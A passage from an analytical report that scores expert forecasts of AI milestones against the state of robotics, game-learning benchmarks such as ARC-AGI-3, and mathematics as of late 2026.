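That approach suits a production line better than a house, where cable has to go through holes in the frame, often with someone pulling from the other side. House wiring also rarely ends in plugs. An electrician strips the insulation, puts each wire under the right terminal, tightens it and folds the stiff copper into a small box. A laboratory might avoid some of this work by using wiring that plugs together, which the survey's description does not exclude.

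The last step is testing. Instruments already do the measuring, so a robot would mainly have to connect them at each point. The tests reliably find a broken circuit or two swapped wires, but a slightly loose terminal can pass and then overheat under load years later. Suppose a house has 300 connections, a robot makes each one properly 99.9% of the time, and the tests miss the bad ones. The chance that the finished house has at least one bad connection is

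1 − 0.999^300 ≈ 26%

A robot that makes each connection correctly 99% of the time would complete a job with five connections without error about 95% of the time. Unlike a proof checker, electrical tests miss some failures, so the robot's work has to be very reliable.

EC&M's *How Cobots Are Changing Electrical Job Sites* describes robotic arms for work on power lines of up to 500,000 volts, but these do not count towards the task because line workers control them remotely and the survey rules out further human input. *AI in Construction*, a guide published in May 2026, describes the useful robots on building sites as narrow machines for jobs such as printing layout lines, tying steel reinforcement and drilling overhead.

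No one has combined these steps in a single system or demonstrated two of them, pulling cable and connecting it, in a house. The task was therefore probably not feasible at the end of 2026. This conclusion is tentative because few laboratories have much reason to try.

### Three physical tasks with earlier dates

Three other tasks in the survey need a robot. The 2023 ranges in the table come from the order of the tasks in the chart by Grace and colleagues.

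| Task | 50% date in 2016 survey | 50% date in 2023 survey | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry like a shop employee | 2022 | 2028 to 2030 | Possibly feasible, not shown at the required speed |
| Assemble any LEGO set | About the end of 2024 | 2030 to 2033 | Probably not feasible |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km on two legs | 2028 | 2030 to 2033 | Almost certainly feasible |
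| Wire a new house | Not on the list | 2040 | Probably not feasible |

The running task has the clearest result. On 19 April 2026, a two-legged robot built by the smartphone maker Honor ran a half marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds without an operator. The human record, which Jacob Kiplimo had set the month before, was 57 minutes 20 seconds, according to Live Science's *Humanoid robots have outpaced human runners in the half-marathon* (2026). In the 2025 race, operators had to guide the robots all the way, and only six teams finished, each in more than two and a half hours, according to China Today's *Showcasing Chinese technological speed* (2026).

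Nobody seems to have staged the 5 km race that the survey describes, but the half marathon is a good substitute. The robot averaged 143.4 seconds per kilometre, or about 11 minutes 57 seconds per 5 km. The fastest people run 5 km in a little under 13 minutes, and the robot kept up its pace for more than four times that distance.

The organisers also multiplied a robot's time by 1.2 if it could not navigate by itself, according to Xinhua's *Humanoid robots shatter human record, showcase autonomy at Beijing half marathon* (2026). Another Honor robot, which was remote-controlled, finished first in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but the penalty raised its time to about 58 minutes, behind three autonomous robots. Around 40% of the entrants ran autonomously.

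One robot fell at the line and another hit a barrier, according to Mint's *Humanoid robot wins Beijing half-marathon, posts time faster than human world record* (2026), but the survey only requires a robot to win. China Today and Xinhua are state media with an interest in making Chinese robots look good, but Live Science gives the same winning time. Machines essentially met this condition about two years before the 2016 date and at least four years before the 2023 one.

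The best evidence on laundry comes from the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026. Global Times' *Games close, China’s humanoid robots race on* (2026) reports that robots in the home event had to tidy objects, handle clothes and respond to new instructions, then resume the interrupted job. A fully autonomous run took more than 20 minutes. Robots from the Chinese company Galbot won the event without an operator.

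This test is harder than folding in one respect, because the robot had to switch between jobs. But Global Times, also a state newspaper, does not report how neatly or quickly the robots worked, and the survey's standard is the quality and speed of the median shop employee. That employee folds a limited range of garments at the same table every day. A laboratory could train a robot for that setting, so the task may be feasible even if no robot can fold the unfamiliar mix of clothes in a stranger's laundry basket.

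Researchers have long been less sure about LEGO. When Zhang and colleagues surveyed them in 2019, 17 people estimated the chance of success, with medians of 30% within five years and 60% within ten. For building an IKEA chair faster than the median person, the medians from 25 people were 50% and 90%. The difference makes sense because a chair has a few large parts, while "any LEGO set" includes sets with thousands of small ones. To finish a 1,000-piece set half the time, a robot that never noticed its mistakes would have to place each piece correctly 99.93% of the time. A good robot would notice some mistakes, but a misplaced piece may only become obvious 200 steps later, when it is buried inside the model.

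The task requires non-specialised hardware, so a laboratory couldn't use a gripper made for bricks. No public demonstration appears to come close to meeting all of the task's requirements.

### Why robots learned to run before they could use their hands

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that computers could match adults at checkers or intelligence tests more easily than they could match a one-year-old at seeing and moving. He attributed this to evolution. Animals have been evolving perception and movement for hundreds of millions of years, so these feel effortless to people even though they require a great deal of computation. Abstract reasoning is recent, and people find it hard partly because they have not evolved to do it well. The observation is now known as Moravec's paradox.

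It is a good reason to distrust human effort as a guide to what machines will find difficult, but it doesn't explain why running is now so far ahead of folding, since both are old bodily skills. Results from the Robot Games show how wide that gap is. One of the Tiangong robots from Beijing ran 400 metres alone in 38.15 seconds, faster than any person has run it. In the 4 × 100 metre relay, the Tiangong team took 4 minutes 11.44 seconds to cover the same distance, more than six times as long, and no other team finished. A team member told Global Times that passing the baton was one of the biggest challenges, because large robots moving at speed on a track 2.1 metres wide can easily collide. Some of the extra time may have come from falls or caution.

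Running is a comparatively good problem for a computer to practise on. The robot's shape and weight are known, the ground is mostly firm, and a program can score each attempt by speed and whether the robot stayed upright. A simulator can reproduce all this fairly accurately. Together, 4,000 simulated robots running in real time collect a year of practice in a little over two hours.

Hands are a harder problem because most of what matters happens at the point of contact. Small differences in friction decide whether a cable slides or sticks. A shirt can take a huge number of shapes. A hand pushing wires into a box blocks the camera's view of them. People rely largely on touch for such work, and when they feel an object start to slip, they tighten their grip before they could have seen it move. Many robots have little or no sense of touch in their fingers, and videos of human work do not record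 the forces involved.

Robots also have no equivalent of the text that language models learn from, which people had already written for other reasons. People have to record most robot data on purpose, often by guiding a robot through the job. If 100 people each did this for 2,000 hours a year, they would record 200,000 hours, or about 23 years of continuous movement, which is very little compared with the text on the internet.

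Real trials are also slow, and establishing high reliability takes many of them. A robot with a true success rate of only 99.9% would still have about a 5% chance of completing 3,000 trials without a failure (0.999^3000 ≈ 0.05). If each trial is a 20-minute household job, 3,000 trials take 1,000 hours, plus the time someone spends putting everything back, which is even harder after the robot has wired a house.

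### Learning from demonstrations and simulation

Much recent work on these problems uses vision-language-action models. A developer starts with a network that has learned from images and text, so it already has some idea of what a sock or a junction box looks like. The developer then trains it to produce movements. At each moment t, the network receives the camera images o_t and an instruction ℓ, and gives a probability to each possible movement a_t. In the simplest version, people first guide a robot through the task many times, and training then lowers

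L(θ) = −Σ log π_θ(a_t | o_t, ℓ)

This is how language models are trained, with movements in place of words. Researchers hope that general knowledge will make up for scarce robot data. A robot that has practised with ten kinds of cup might handle an eleventh because its network was trained on pictures of thousands of cups. The weakness is that pictures contain little information about how an object feels when pushed, even though they show a lot about what it is.

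Copying people has a second weakness. When the robot makes a small mistake, it may end up in a position that no demonstrator was ever in, and there it is more likely to make another. Suppose a job takes T steps, the chance of a first mistake at each step is ε, and the robot never recovers. A mistake at step t spoils the remaining T − t steps, so the average number of spoiled steps is roughly

ε × T²/2

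A robot that has a one in 10,000 chance of making a mistake at each step, and can't recover from one, will spoil an average of about 50 steps in a 1,000-step task. If it corrected every mistake on the next step, the average would be 0.1. Without recovery, the number of spoiled steps grows with the square of the task's length, so a robot that is fine at folding one towel can be poor at tidying a whole room. Developers therefore also record demonstrations of people recovering from mistakes, or let the robot practise and reward it for finishing.

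A robot can practice much more in simulation, but it can learn habits that only work there. To prevent this, researchers usually vary the simulated friction, weights, lighting and delays at random, so that the real world is one more variation. This has worked very well for legged robots. It works less well for handling cloth and cable, because the simulator must calculate how they bend and stick at every point of contact, and errors in those calculations can change the outcome completely.

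Wang He, the founder and chief technology officer of Galbot, told Global Times that the household and shop events at the 2026 Games were significantly harder than the previous year's. They required up to 20 or 30 minutes of continuous work, and Galbot's robots won three of them autonomously. He also said that robots can handle clothes after training on data for that purpose, but their success rate may drop with unfamiliar objects or in unfamiliar places.

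Wang did not say how much the success rate drops in an unfamiliar room, which is the most important number for wiring because every new house is unfamiliar. A robot that succeeds 95% of the time in the room where it trained and 60% of the time next door could still win a competition, but it would be useless to a builder. Wang's caution is more convincing than his praise because he has robots to sell and had just won three gold medals.

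### Whether physical work will outlast mathematics

In 2023, researchers expected machines to be able to wire a house before doing either of the two mathematical tasks also expected to come late. The open-problem task now seems feasible and wiring does not, so researchers had those two in the wrong order. It is still unclear whether machines will master wiring or the theorem task first.

People who follow robotics disagree about how long the remaining work will take. Chen Jing, vice president of the Technology and Strategy Research Institute, told Global Times that the main obstacles to large-scale use are reliability, cost, dexterous manipulation and new situations. Zhou Changjiu, president of the RoboCup Asia-Pacific Confederation, added trust, since people must believe a robot is safe before they let it into their homes. The survey sets trust aside and puts hardly any limit on cost, so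 neither would delay the wiring date much. The other three obstacles would, because a robot wiring a house must handle parts skilfully, make hundreds of sound connections and work in a building it has never been in before.

The main evidence for faster progress comes from the past year. The best robot time for 1,500 metres fell from 6 minutes 34 seconds to 2 minutes 22 seconds between the 2025 and 2026 Games. Harold Ruiter, a Dutch robot operator who competed in both, called the pace of development in China "incredible". According to Xinhua, many teams in the half marathon used the same few standard robots and competed mainly on software. If software is the main limit, a breakthrough could spread quickly to existing robots.

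However, faster running is weak evidence about how well robots can use their hands. Honor's winning robot has simple blades instead of hands, according to Live Science, so it could not pick up a screwdriver. The household events are better evidence, but the only year-on-year comparison comes from a competitor.

In 2016, researchers were too pessimistic about running and too optimistic about laundry and LEGO, the two tasks that need hands. The dates they gave for both passed without a demonstration. If that pattern holds, the 2040 forecast for wiring is not obviously too late, even though dates for mathematics from the same survey look decades too late.

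AI researchers may never have expected machines to master physical work last. Hardly any of the occupations they expected to be automated latest were manual. But Grace and colleagues suggest in their 2024 preprint that some respondents may think of physical manipulation when they imagine automating an occupation and forget it when they imagine automating a task. These respondents would give early dates for "every task" without having considered plumbing or wiring.

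The strongest reason to expect wiring to outlast the theorem task is that learning from a failure takes longer. AI can help engineers design better grippers, write control software and build more accurate simulators, which may speed up robotics a lot. But engineers must still test the robot in real houses to find out what the simulator got wrong, and each attempt takes hours. In that time, a laboratory can check thousands of attempted proofs. The best argument on the other side is that the survey's wiring task is limited to one kind of new house. A team with a huge budget can work at any speed, with tools and connectors of its own choice, and nobody has to judge whether the result is interesting.

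## Learning a game or a physical law from little experience

Some of the survey's tasks are hard only because experience is limited. In the Go task, a program can play only as many games as the best players have played, and in one of the Atari tasks it gets 20 minutes of practice. The virtual-world task has no set limit, but the machine must work out the world's laws from its time there. In 2023, researchers expected machines to manage the Atari task by 2028, the Go task by about 2033 and the virtual-world task by 2035.

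By late 2026 the Atari task was probably feasible, and so was the virtual-world task if judged by its own example. It is unclear whether the Go task was feasible, partly because hardly anyone has a reason to attempt it.

### Practice in Go and Atari

Sample efficiency is a measure of how much experience a learner needs to reach a given standard. If a person needs N_p games and a program needs N_m, the program's efficiency relative to the person is

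E = N_p / N_m

The survey organisers guessed that AlphaGo had played about a hundred million games by the time it beat Lee Sedol in 2016, and that Lee had played 50,000, so AlphaGo's E was 0.0005. In 2017, DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero started from the rules alone and played 4.9 million games in three days. After about 36 hours, it overtook the version that had beaten Lee. If it played at a steady rate, it needed about 2.5 million games to do so, or 50 times Lee's total, which gives an E of 0.02.

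Self-play uses experience inefficiently because the only outside information in a game is who won, after some 200 moves. A professional player reviews a lost game to find the move that lost it, and often has a teacher to explain why that move was a mistake.

Progress was faster on Atari games. In 2020 DeepMind's Agent57 became the first program to beat the standard human score on all 57 games in the usual set, but it needed about 78 billion frames on the slowest game, or 41 years of continuous play. Two years later, a successor needed about 390 million frames, or 75 days.

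EfficientZero, a 2021 program from a group led by Tsinghua University, had less than two hours of play on each of 26 games. It learns to predict how a game will respond and plans its moves using those predictions. Researchers compare programs on this test with a professional tester who had practised for about two hours:

score = (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

EfficientZero's median score was just above 1, so it matched or beat the tester on about half the games.

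The survey's task allows less practice than EfficientZero had, but a program only has to beat novices. Twenty minutes of play is 72,000 frames, or 18,000 decisions at the usual four frames each, whereas EfficientZero had 100,000. The 26 games are easier for learning programs than the full Atari set, so success on half of them does not imply success on half of all Atari games. With five more years of research to draw on, a leading laboratory could still very likely meet the condition.

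The best-known Go programs since AlphaGo Zero have still trained on millions of games. Their developers want strong play with little computation, and the number of games hardly matters for that. The lack of a demonstration that a program can learn Go from few games is therefore only weak evidence that it can't be done.

The Go condition also has a loophole, because the survey doesn't specify whether simulating the game counts as thinking or as practice. A program that knows the rules can simulate the game perfectly, and AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations before each move in its self-play games. At that rate, 50,000 games of 200 moves would include 16 billion simulations.

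### Whether reading counts as experience

Language models make the Go condition even more ambiguous. A model has probably been trained on Go books, commentaries and many records of professional games. If each record counts as a training game, the model may have reached the limit before it plays at all. If records don't count, a laboratory could train a program on every published game and claim that it had never practised. Human professionals also study thousands of games they did not play, so neither interpretation is obviously fair.

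The full task descriptions, which Grace and colleagues print in an appendix, differ in what earlier training they allow. A system that has to learn a random computer game in ten minutes "may train on other games", and one that has to recognise an object from a single picture may train on pictures of other objects. The Atari tasks rule out game-specific knowledge, which any model trained on text about Pac-Man already has. A simple program with no such training could therefore qualify when a far more capable language model would not.

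A sensible rule is to allow general knowledge but not practice at the task itself. People also come to a new game after years of seeing, handling objects and playing other games. The rule is hard to apply to Go, which people have written about for centuries, and much easier to apply to a world that nobody has described.

### Finding the equations of a virtual world

Programs have extracted equations from measurements for decades. In 2009 Michael Schmidt and Hod Lipson of Cornell University published a program that recovered laws of motion for a double pendulum from motion-tracking data. The method, symbolic regression, searches for a short formula that fits the data.

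One version starts with an object's position x at regular intervals Δt and estimates its acceleration:

a_t ≈ (x_(t+1) − 2x_t + x_(t−1)) / Δt²

It then chooses from a long list of possible terms f_j, such as a constant, the speed v or its square, and gives each a weight c_j so as to minimise

Σ_t (a_t − Σ_j c_j f_j(x_t, v_t))² + λ × (number of c_j that are not zero)

The penalty λ discourages unnecessary terms. For a ball falling through air, the search should keep only gravity and drag.

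Measurement error can ruin the first step. If each position is off by about a millimetre at random and the program samples 60 times a second, the error in the acceleration is about √6 × 0.001 × 60² ≈ 8.8 m/s², almost as large as the acceleration due to gravity. At six samples a second, it falls to 0.09 m/s². Noise matters less in a virtual world, where a machine can often read positions exactly and repeat an experiment thousands of times.

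Language models can guide the search for a formula. A model proposes one, ordinary software fits the constants and reports the error, and the model revises its proposal. Its knowledge of physics makes good guesses more likely.

The survey's example is a ball that obeys Newton's laws. A leading laboratory could surely combine this kind of search with an agent that runs the experiments, so the task in this example is probably feasible about nine years before its forecast date. A world with unfamiliar laws would be much harder, because the machine would have to decide which things on the screen are objects, which quantities matter and which experiment would distinguish two possible laws.

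### The ARC-AGI-3 games

The closest current test of learning an unfamiliar world is ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 small computer games. The ARC Prize Foundation, co-founded by Mike Knoop and François Chollet, released it in March 2026 and explains the design in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Players see a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or the goal, and AI systems are told only that they are playing a game and should win.

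The games draw on basic ideas, for example that objects persist and can collide, and avoid words, numbers and familiar symbols. To check that two games differed enough, the designers asked whether a program at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions could solve both. They made 25 games public and kept the other 110 private, reserving half of the private games for testing commercial models.

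The score depends on how many actions a player needs. If the human baseline for a level is h actions and the machine takes a, it earns

S = (h/a)²

with a cap slightly above 1, and later levels count for more. Thinking costs nothing. A machine that takes twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25%, and the foundation stops it at about five times the human count, where finishing the level would earn 4%. At release, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. It therefore cannot have completed more than about an eighth of the levels, counted by weight.

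Ten members of the public tried each game, and the foundation kept it only if at least two finished. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports 458 participants in total. The baseline for each level is now the median number of actions among the people who completed it. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, the original baseline was the second-best of ten players, and the best score at launch under it was 0.37%.

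The claim that humans can solve 100% of the ARC-AGI-3 games means that at least two people solved each one. The forum post *momom2's shortform* calls the comparison with AI "basically p-hacking". OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored 48% on the public games. The criticism of the launch claim is fair, but high scores by machines are more impressive against a demanding baseline.

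Scores stayed low for only a few months. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports a score of 0.43% for GPT-5.5. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.8%, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% in September, which still appears to be the highest verified result on the standard harness. A model could get that score by completing every level with about 26% more actions than the baseline, or by matching the baseline on some levels and failing the rest.

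### Why 99.9% is not comparable

A harness is the software that connects a model to the games and determines what it can remember. The standard harness preserves only the notes that a model chooses to write. ARC Prize also tested Astra with a "Provider Adapter", which keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarises the conversation when it gets too long. The results on the private games reserved for commercial models were very different:

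| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

OpenAI had found the reason in July, while testing GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters, enough for about 42 screens of 4,096 cells. Fixing both problems raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

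Astra's results suggest that memory matters more than extra thinking. It scored higher in the adapter with reasoning turned off than in the standard harness at maximum effort. In the standard harness, it scored higher with no reasoning than with a little, possibly because without hidden reasoning it wrote more of its thinking into its notes, which the harness preserves.

The 99.9% should therefore not be compared with March's 0.50% or GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* acknowledges that the site's own launch coverage compared it with the 7.8%. The rise from 0.50% to 62.7% is the better measure of progress between models.

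But the adapter result is more relevant to the survey, which is about what a laboratory could build. Human players also remember what they were thinking a move ago. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet similarly rejects harnesses made for the benchmark but accepts general settings open to all users. Tests of a handmade harness from Duke University support his objection to benchmark-specific harnesses. With it, Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a version of one game and zero on another.

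### Whether these scores count towards the survey tasks

In the adapter, Astra at maximum effort needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and on average 51.7% fewer. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) equates action efficiency with learning efficiency, which is reasonable only if the amount of thinking doesn't matter and neither the model nor the humans have practised on similar games. Action counts also reveal little about how a player learned the rules. *How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (2026) therefore records people thinking aloud as they play, to compare with records of models playing the same games.

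Anthropic may have trained Opus 5 on similar games. It developed the model after the format became public, and The Decoder reports that the model improved much less on Witness, a private set of puzzle games by Guanghan Ning. When a game combined rules in a less familiar way, Opus 5 scored below its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Ning thinks this pattern is consistent with training on data from the same genre, though his test cannot show what data Anthropic used. Keeping games private prevents a model from memorising them, but a developer can still train it on thousands of imitations.

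This weakens ARC-AGI-3 more as a test of general intelligence than as evidence about the survey's computer-game task, which explicitly allows training on other games. The ARC scores are most relevant to that task, but they don't show whether AI can do it, because a randomly chosen computer game may be fast and three-dimensional, while ARC-AGI-3's games are turn-based puzzles with fixed rules. OpenAI's report that GPT-5.6 Sol completed a randomised challenge in Slay the Spire 2, a game released after the model's training data ended, adds a little evidence that AI can do the task, but that game is also turn-based and is a sequel to a well-known one.

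The scores provide almost no information about Go. ARC Prize observes that once a leading model understands how a game works, it generally plays about as efficiently as a person. A beginner can learn the rules of Go in minutes, and nearly all the difficulty comes afterwards.

Machines are closer to mastering the virtual-world task. Astra recorded objects, positions and rules in a compact code of its own. When it could also run programs, it wrote separate ones for the fights and moving patrols in a maze game, and another to check its predictions against its observations. *Schema* (2026) builds on the same idea with agents that infer a program describing an unknown environment. It tests them on the 25 public games, but ARC Prize does not accept results on these games as evidence of progress because developers can prepare for them.

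These programs describe worlds that change in steps, whereas the survey task requires differential equations, which describe continuous change. The difference is smaller than it sounds, because a game engine also calculates motion in small steps, and symbolic regression can turn measurements of that motion into equations. A laboratory could test the whole task directly by inventing a force law that appears in no textbook, giving an agent only the screen and the controls, and asking it for the equations.

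## How well the dates and their order have held up

The 2016 forecasts did better on the average timing of tasks than on their order. By early 2023, machines had done about as many of the 32 tasks as researchers had expected by then, but more than half of the completed tasks were ones researchers had expected to come later.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Patrick Levermore checked all 32 tasks in February 2023, about six and a half years after the survey, in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The survey defined a task as "feasible" if a laboratory could build a system to do it within a year, so he compared what AI had publicly done by then with the chances researchers had given of each task being feasible five and a half years after the survey.

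He used the median answers of people who had named years, and rounded down. If they expected a 10% chance after five years and a 50% chance after ten, he scored the forecast as 10%. He then calculated the Brier score, which is the average squared error of a set of probabilities:

B = (1/N) × Σ (p_i − o_i)²

Here N is the number of tasks, p_i is the chance that forecasters gave task i, and o_i is 1 if machines achieved the task and 0 if they didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25. The researchers scored 0.21, which Levermore considers fairly good.

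His published medians and verdicts are enough to work out where the errors came from:

| Chance by the cut-off, as scored | Tasks | Happened | Sum of squared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 24 | 6 | 5.04 |
| 50% | 7 | 3 | 1.75 |
| 90% | 1 | 1 | 0.01 |
| All tasks | 32 | 10 | 6.80 |

Most of the error came from six tasks that machines achieved even though researchers had given them a low chance of doing so. The tasks were writing Python code, transcribing speech, changing the camera angle of a video, explaining a machine's moves in a game, and answering two kinds of open question.

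Levermore estimates that the researchers expected about nine successes. A forecaster who knew only that number and gave every task a 28% chance would have scored 0.216, almost the same as the researchers. The researchers were good at predicting how many tasks machines would do, but their views on which ones did little to improve their accuracy.

Levermore judges the order more favorably. He shuffled the forecasts among the tasks at random, got a much worse score of 0.31, and took this as slight evidence that researchers knew which areas would progress fastest. But he shuffled them only once. The average over all possible shuffles is 0.27, and about one shuffle in nine would do at least as well as the real forecasts. Comparing each of the ten completed tasks with each of the 22 others gives a similar result. Researchers had predicted an earlier date for the completed task in 105 pairs, a later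 date in 57, and the same date in 58.

He also tested whether the dates were too early or too late overall. Making every wait 1.5 times longer worsened the score to about 0.27, and dividing every wait by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. This suggests that the dates had no large overall bias, although rounding exaggerates the effect of the longer waits. Thirteen tasks had reached their 10% chance at exactly five years, just before the cut-off, so even a small delay pushed them below 10%. If those tasks still count as 10%, the score with longer waits is 0.24.

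These differences are small compared with the uncertainty about the verdicts. Levermore's 90% confidence interval for the number of completed tasks ran from 7 to 15. When he changed two verdicts after publication, the score moved from 0.19 to 0.21.

Other forecasts about AI have had similar scores. The AI policy researcher Miles Brundage scored his own predictions for 2017 at 0.22 in *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (2018). An outside analysis gave users of the forecasting site Metaculus 0.237 on yes-or-no questions about AI, but Metaculus objects that the analysis covered only a small part of the relevant questions. Scores on different questions are only loosely comparable, because some questions are much easier than others.

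### The latest tasks at the end of 2026

Levermore's check came too soon to test the late dates. The table below updates the record to December 2026 for nine tasks: the six that respondents put more than ten years away in 2023, and the three others they had dated latest in 2016. The dates come from the surveys by Grace and colleagues, except the 2024 date, which Todd reported.

A task counts as met if a machine has publicly done it or a clearly harder task of the same kind. It counts as unmet if no public result covers the whole task and the closest systems fall short at a step the survey requires. It counts as disputed if whether a machine has met it depends on how one reads the survey's condition or on an untested part of the task.

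| Task | 50% date in 2016 | 50% date in 2023 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solve a long-standing open problem | – | 2050 (2054 in the 2024 survey) | Disputed, probably feasible | People redirected the agents during the Navier–Stokes run |
| Prove theorems fit for top journals | 2059 | 2045 | Disputed | Nobody has tested whether machines can choose what to prove |
| Research and write a machine-learning paper | – | 2042 | Unmet | Expert graders rejected the agents' papers |
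| Wire a new house | – | 2040 | Unmet | No public demonstration of a robot pulling and connecting cable in a house |
| Work out the equations of a virtual world | 2031 | 2035 | Disputed, probably feasible | Likely for ordinary mechanics, untested for unfamiliar laws |
| Replicate a machine-learning paper | – | 2035 | Disputed, probably feasible | The existing benchmarks don't apply the required standard |
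| Beat the best Go players after equal practice | 2034 | About 2033 | Disputed | It is unclear what counts as practice |
| Match the best Putnam entrants | 2050 | 2030 to 2033 | Met | AI has solved much harder research problems |
| Write a bestseller | 2049 | About 2030 | Disputed | There is no agreed test of "good enough" |

The Putnam forecast is the clearest error in the 2016 dates. Among respondents who gave probabilities, the median chance of success within ten years was 5%. This doesn't prove that they reasoned badly, since events with a 5% chance do sometimes happen.

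A 50% date is easy to misread as a prediction that nothing will happen before it. The fairer test is how likely the respondents thought success was by now. If the average curve for each task in 2023 was roughly exponential, with an even chance after m years, then the chance of success by the end of 2026 was

p = 1 − 2^(−3.2/m)

This gives an 8% chance for the open problem, 17% each for replicating a paper and the virtual world, and an expected 0.7 successes across all six late tasks. Three of the six are probably feasible. If the tasks were independent, the chance of three or more successes would be about 3%, but they aren't, because better language models probably helped with all three. The late dates given in 2023 therefore look too late, though the evidence is weaker than the open problem's gap of more than 20 years suggests.

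How accurate the forecasts were depends almost entirely on which tasks count as done. If none of the six does, these probabilities have a Brier score of 0.02, which is excellent. If the three probably feasible tasks do, the score is 0.38, much worse than answering 50% every time. Nobody is responsible for deciding which verdict is right. Zhang and colleagues reduced this problem in 2019 by requiring that someone had made the achievement public. In LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asks when more than half of the panel will agree that artificial general intelligence exists. A panel could judge ESPAI's tasks in the same way.

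The record so far is also one-sided. In 2026, we can already find that a forecast of 2040 was too late, because a machine may have done the task, but we can't yet find that it was too early. If robots still can't wire a house in 2060, for example, the wiring forecast was probably too optimistic, but scoring it today can't show that. The dates forecast in 2016 for laundry and LEGO have already passed, and both were too early.

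The predicted order of the late tasks has held up somewhat better than their dates. Four of the nine tasks are met or probably feasible and two are unmet, which gives eight pairs with one task from each group. The 2023 respondents put the met or feasible task first in six of these pairs. Both errors involve the open problem, which they put last of all 39 tasks. The 2016 respondents made a larger error by expecting machines to fold laundry 28 years before matching the best Putnam entrants.

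### What makes a task late

A task might have a late date because it requires original ideas, has to be done as well as the best humans do it, takes a long time, or involves handling objects. It might also have one because experience is scarce or the result is slow to check. If one of these is the real obstacle, it should be common among the tasks machines still can't do and rare among the ones they can.

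The next table shows the results of this test for the six tasks above that have a fairly clear verdict, plus running 5 km and assembling LEGO. Some entries are judgement calls.

| Task | Original ideas | Best human level | Long work | Handling objects | Scarce experience | Quick check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Met or probably feasible** | | | | | | |
| Putnam | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
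| Open problem | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Virtual world | No | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Replicate a paper | No | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Run 5 km | No | Yes | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Unmet or probably not feasible** | | | | | | |
| Machine-learning paper | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Wire a house | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| LEGO | No | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |

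The need to match the best humans is the weakest explanation for which tasks remain unmastered. Machines have reached that level in the Putnam math competition and in running, but they still fall short on wiring and LEGO assembly, which require only ordinary competence.

Originality doesn't explain the order much better. Solving the open problem seems to need at least as much originality as writing a typical conference paper, yet only the open problem is probably feasible. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) lists genuinely new problems among the areas where people keep a decisive advantage. But most of its evidence is from 2025 or earlier, and the mathematical results and ARC-AGI-3 scores of 2026 count against that claim.

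All three unfinished tasks involve long work, so length seems a more promising explanation. Margondai and colleagues cite a comparison on RE-Bench, a set of open-ended machine-learning problems, in which the best agents scored about four times as high as human experts when both had two hours. With 32 hours, the humans scored twice as high as the agents. But those agents were much older, and the Navier–Stokes agents succeeded after working for 88 hours. Length seems to matter most when mistakes go unnoticed and pile up, and less when a program can check each step, because the long task then becomes a series of short ones.

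Having little experience to learn from has proved less of an obstacle than the 2016 dates implied. Language models still learn very inefficiently overall. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, according to Margondai and colleagues, and models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. But the survey's tasks mostly limit practice at the task itself, and a model can still use general knowledge from everything it has read, though Go may be an exception.

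The lack of a quick check fits the order best. All five tasks that have been met or are probably feasible have one. Developers can check the machine's answer against a proof checker, a published result, a measurement or a stopwatch, and then let it try again. Of the three unfinished tasks, only LEGO has a quick check, since developers can compare a camera image of the finished model with the picture on the box. The difficulty there is handling the pieces, and practice with real ones is slow. Margondai and colleagues cite a figure from Stanford's 2026 AI Index that robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks.

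Two obstacles, the lack of a quick check and the handling of objects, account for all eight tasks. With six explanations and only eight tasks, some pair was quite likely to fit, so the match is not strong evidence for these two.

Answering open-ended questions also complicates the explanation. No program can reliably tell a good answer from a bad one, yet Levermore judged that machines could give good answers by early 2023, sooner than researchers had expected. People had already written an enormous number of such answers for models to imitate. The lack of an automatic check therefore delays a task mainly when there are also few recorded examples of people doing it well. Machine-learning papers are a partial exception because many thousands exist, but they record the finished argument and leave out most of the failed experiments and changes of mind.

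Levermore found that AI had progressed more slowly in games than researchers expected, even though games come with a score. Of the 32 tasks he assessed, beating the best players at Angry Birds had the second-earliest predicted date, but he found no public success. This is probably because laboratories moved on to language models and had little to gain from Angry Birds. He counted only public achievements, so his result may reflect the laboratories' interests as much as the difficulty of games.

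### Forecasts one year ahead

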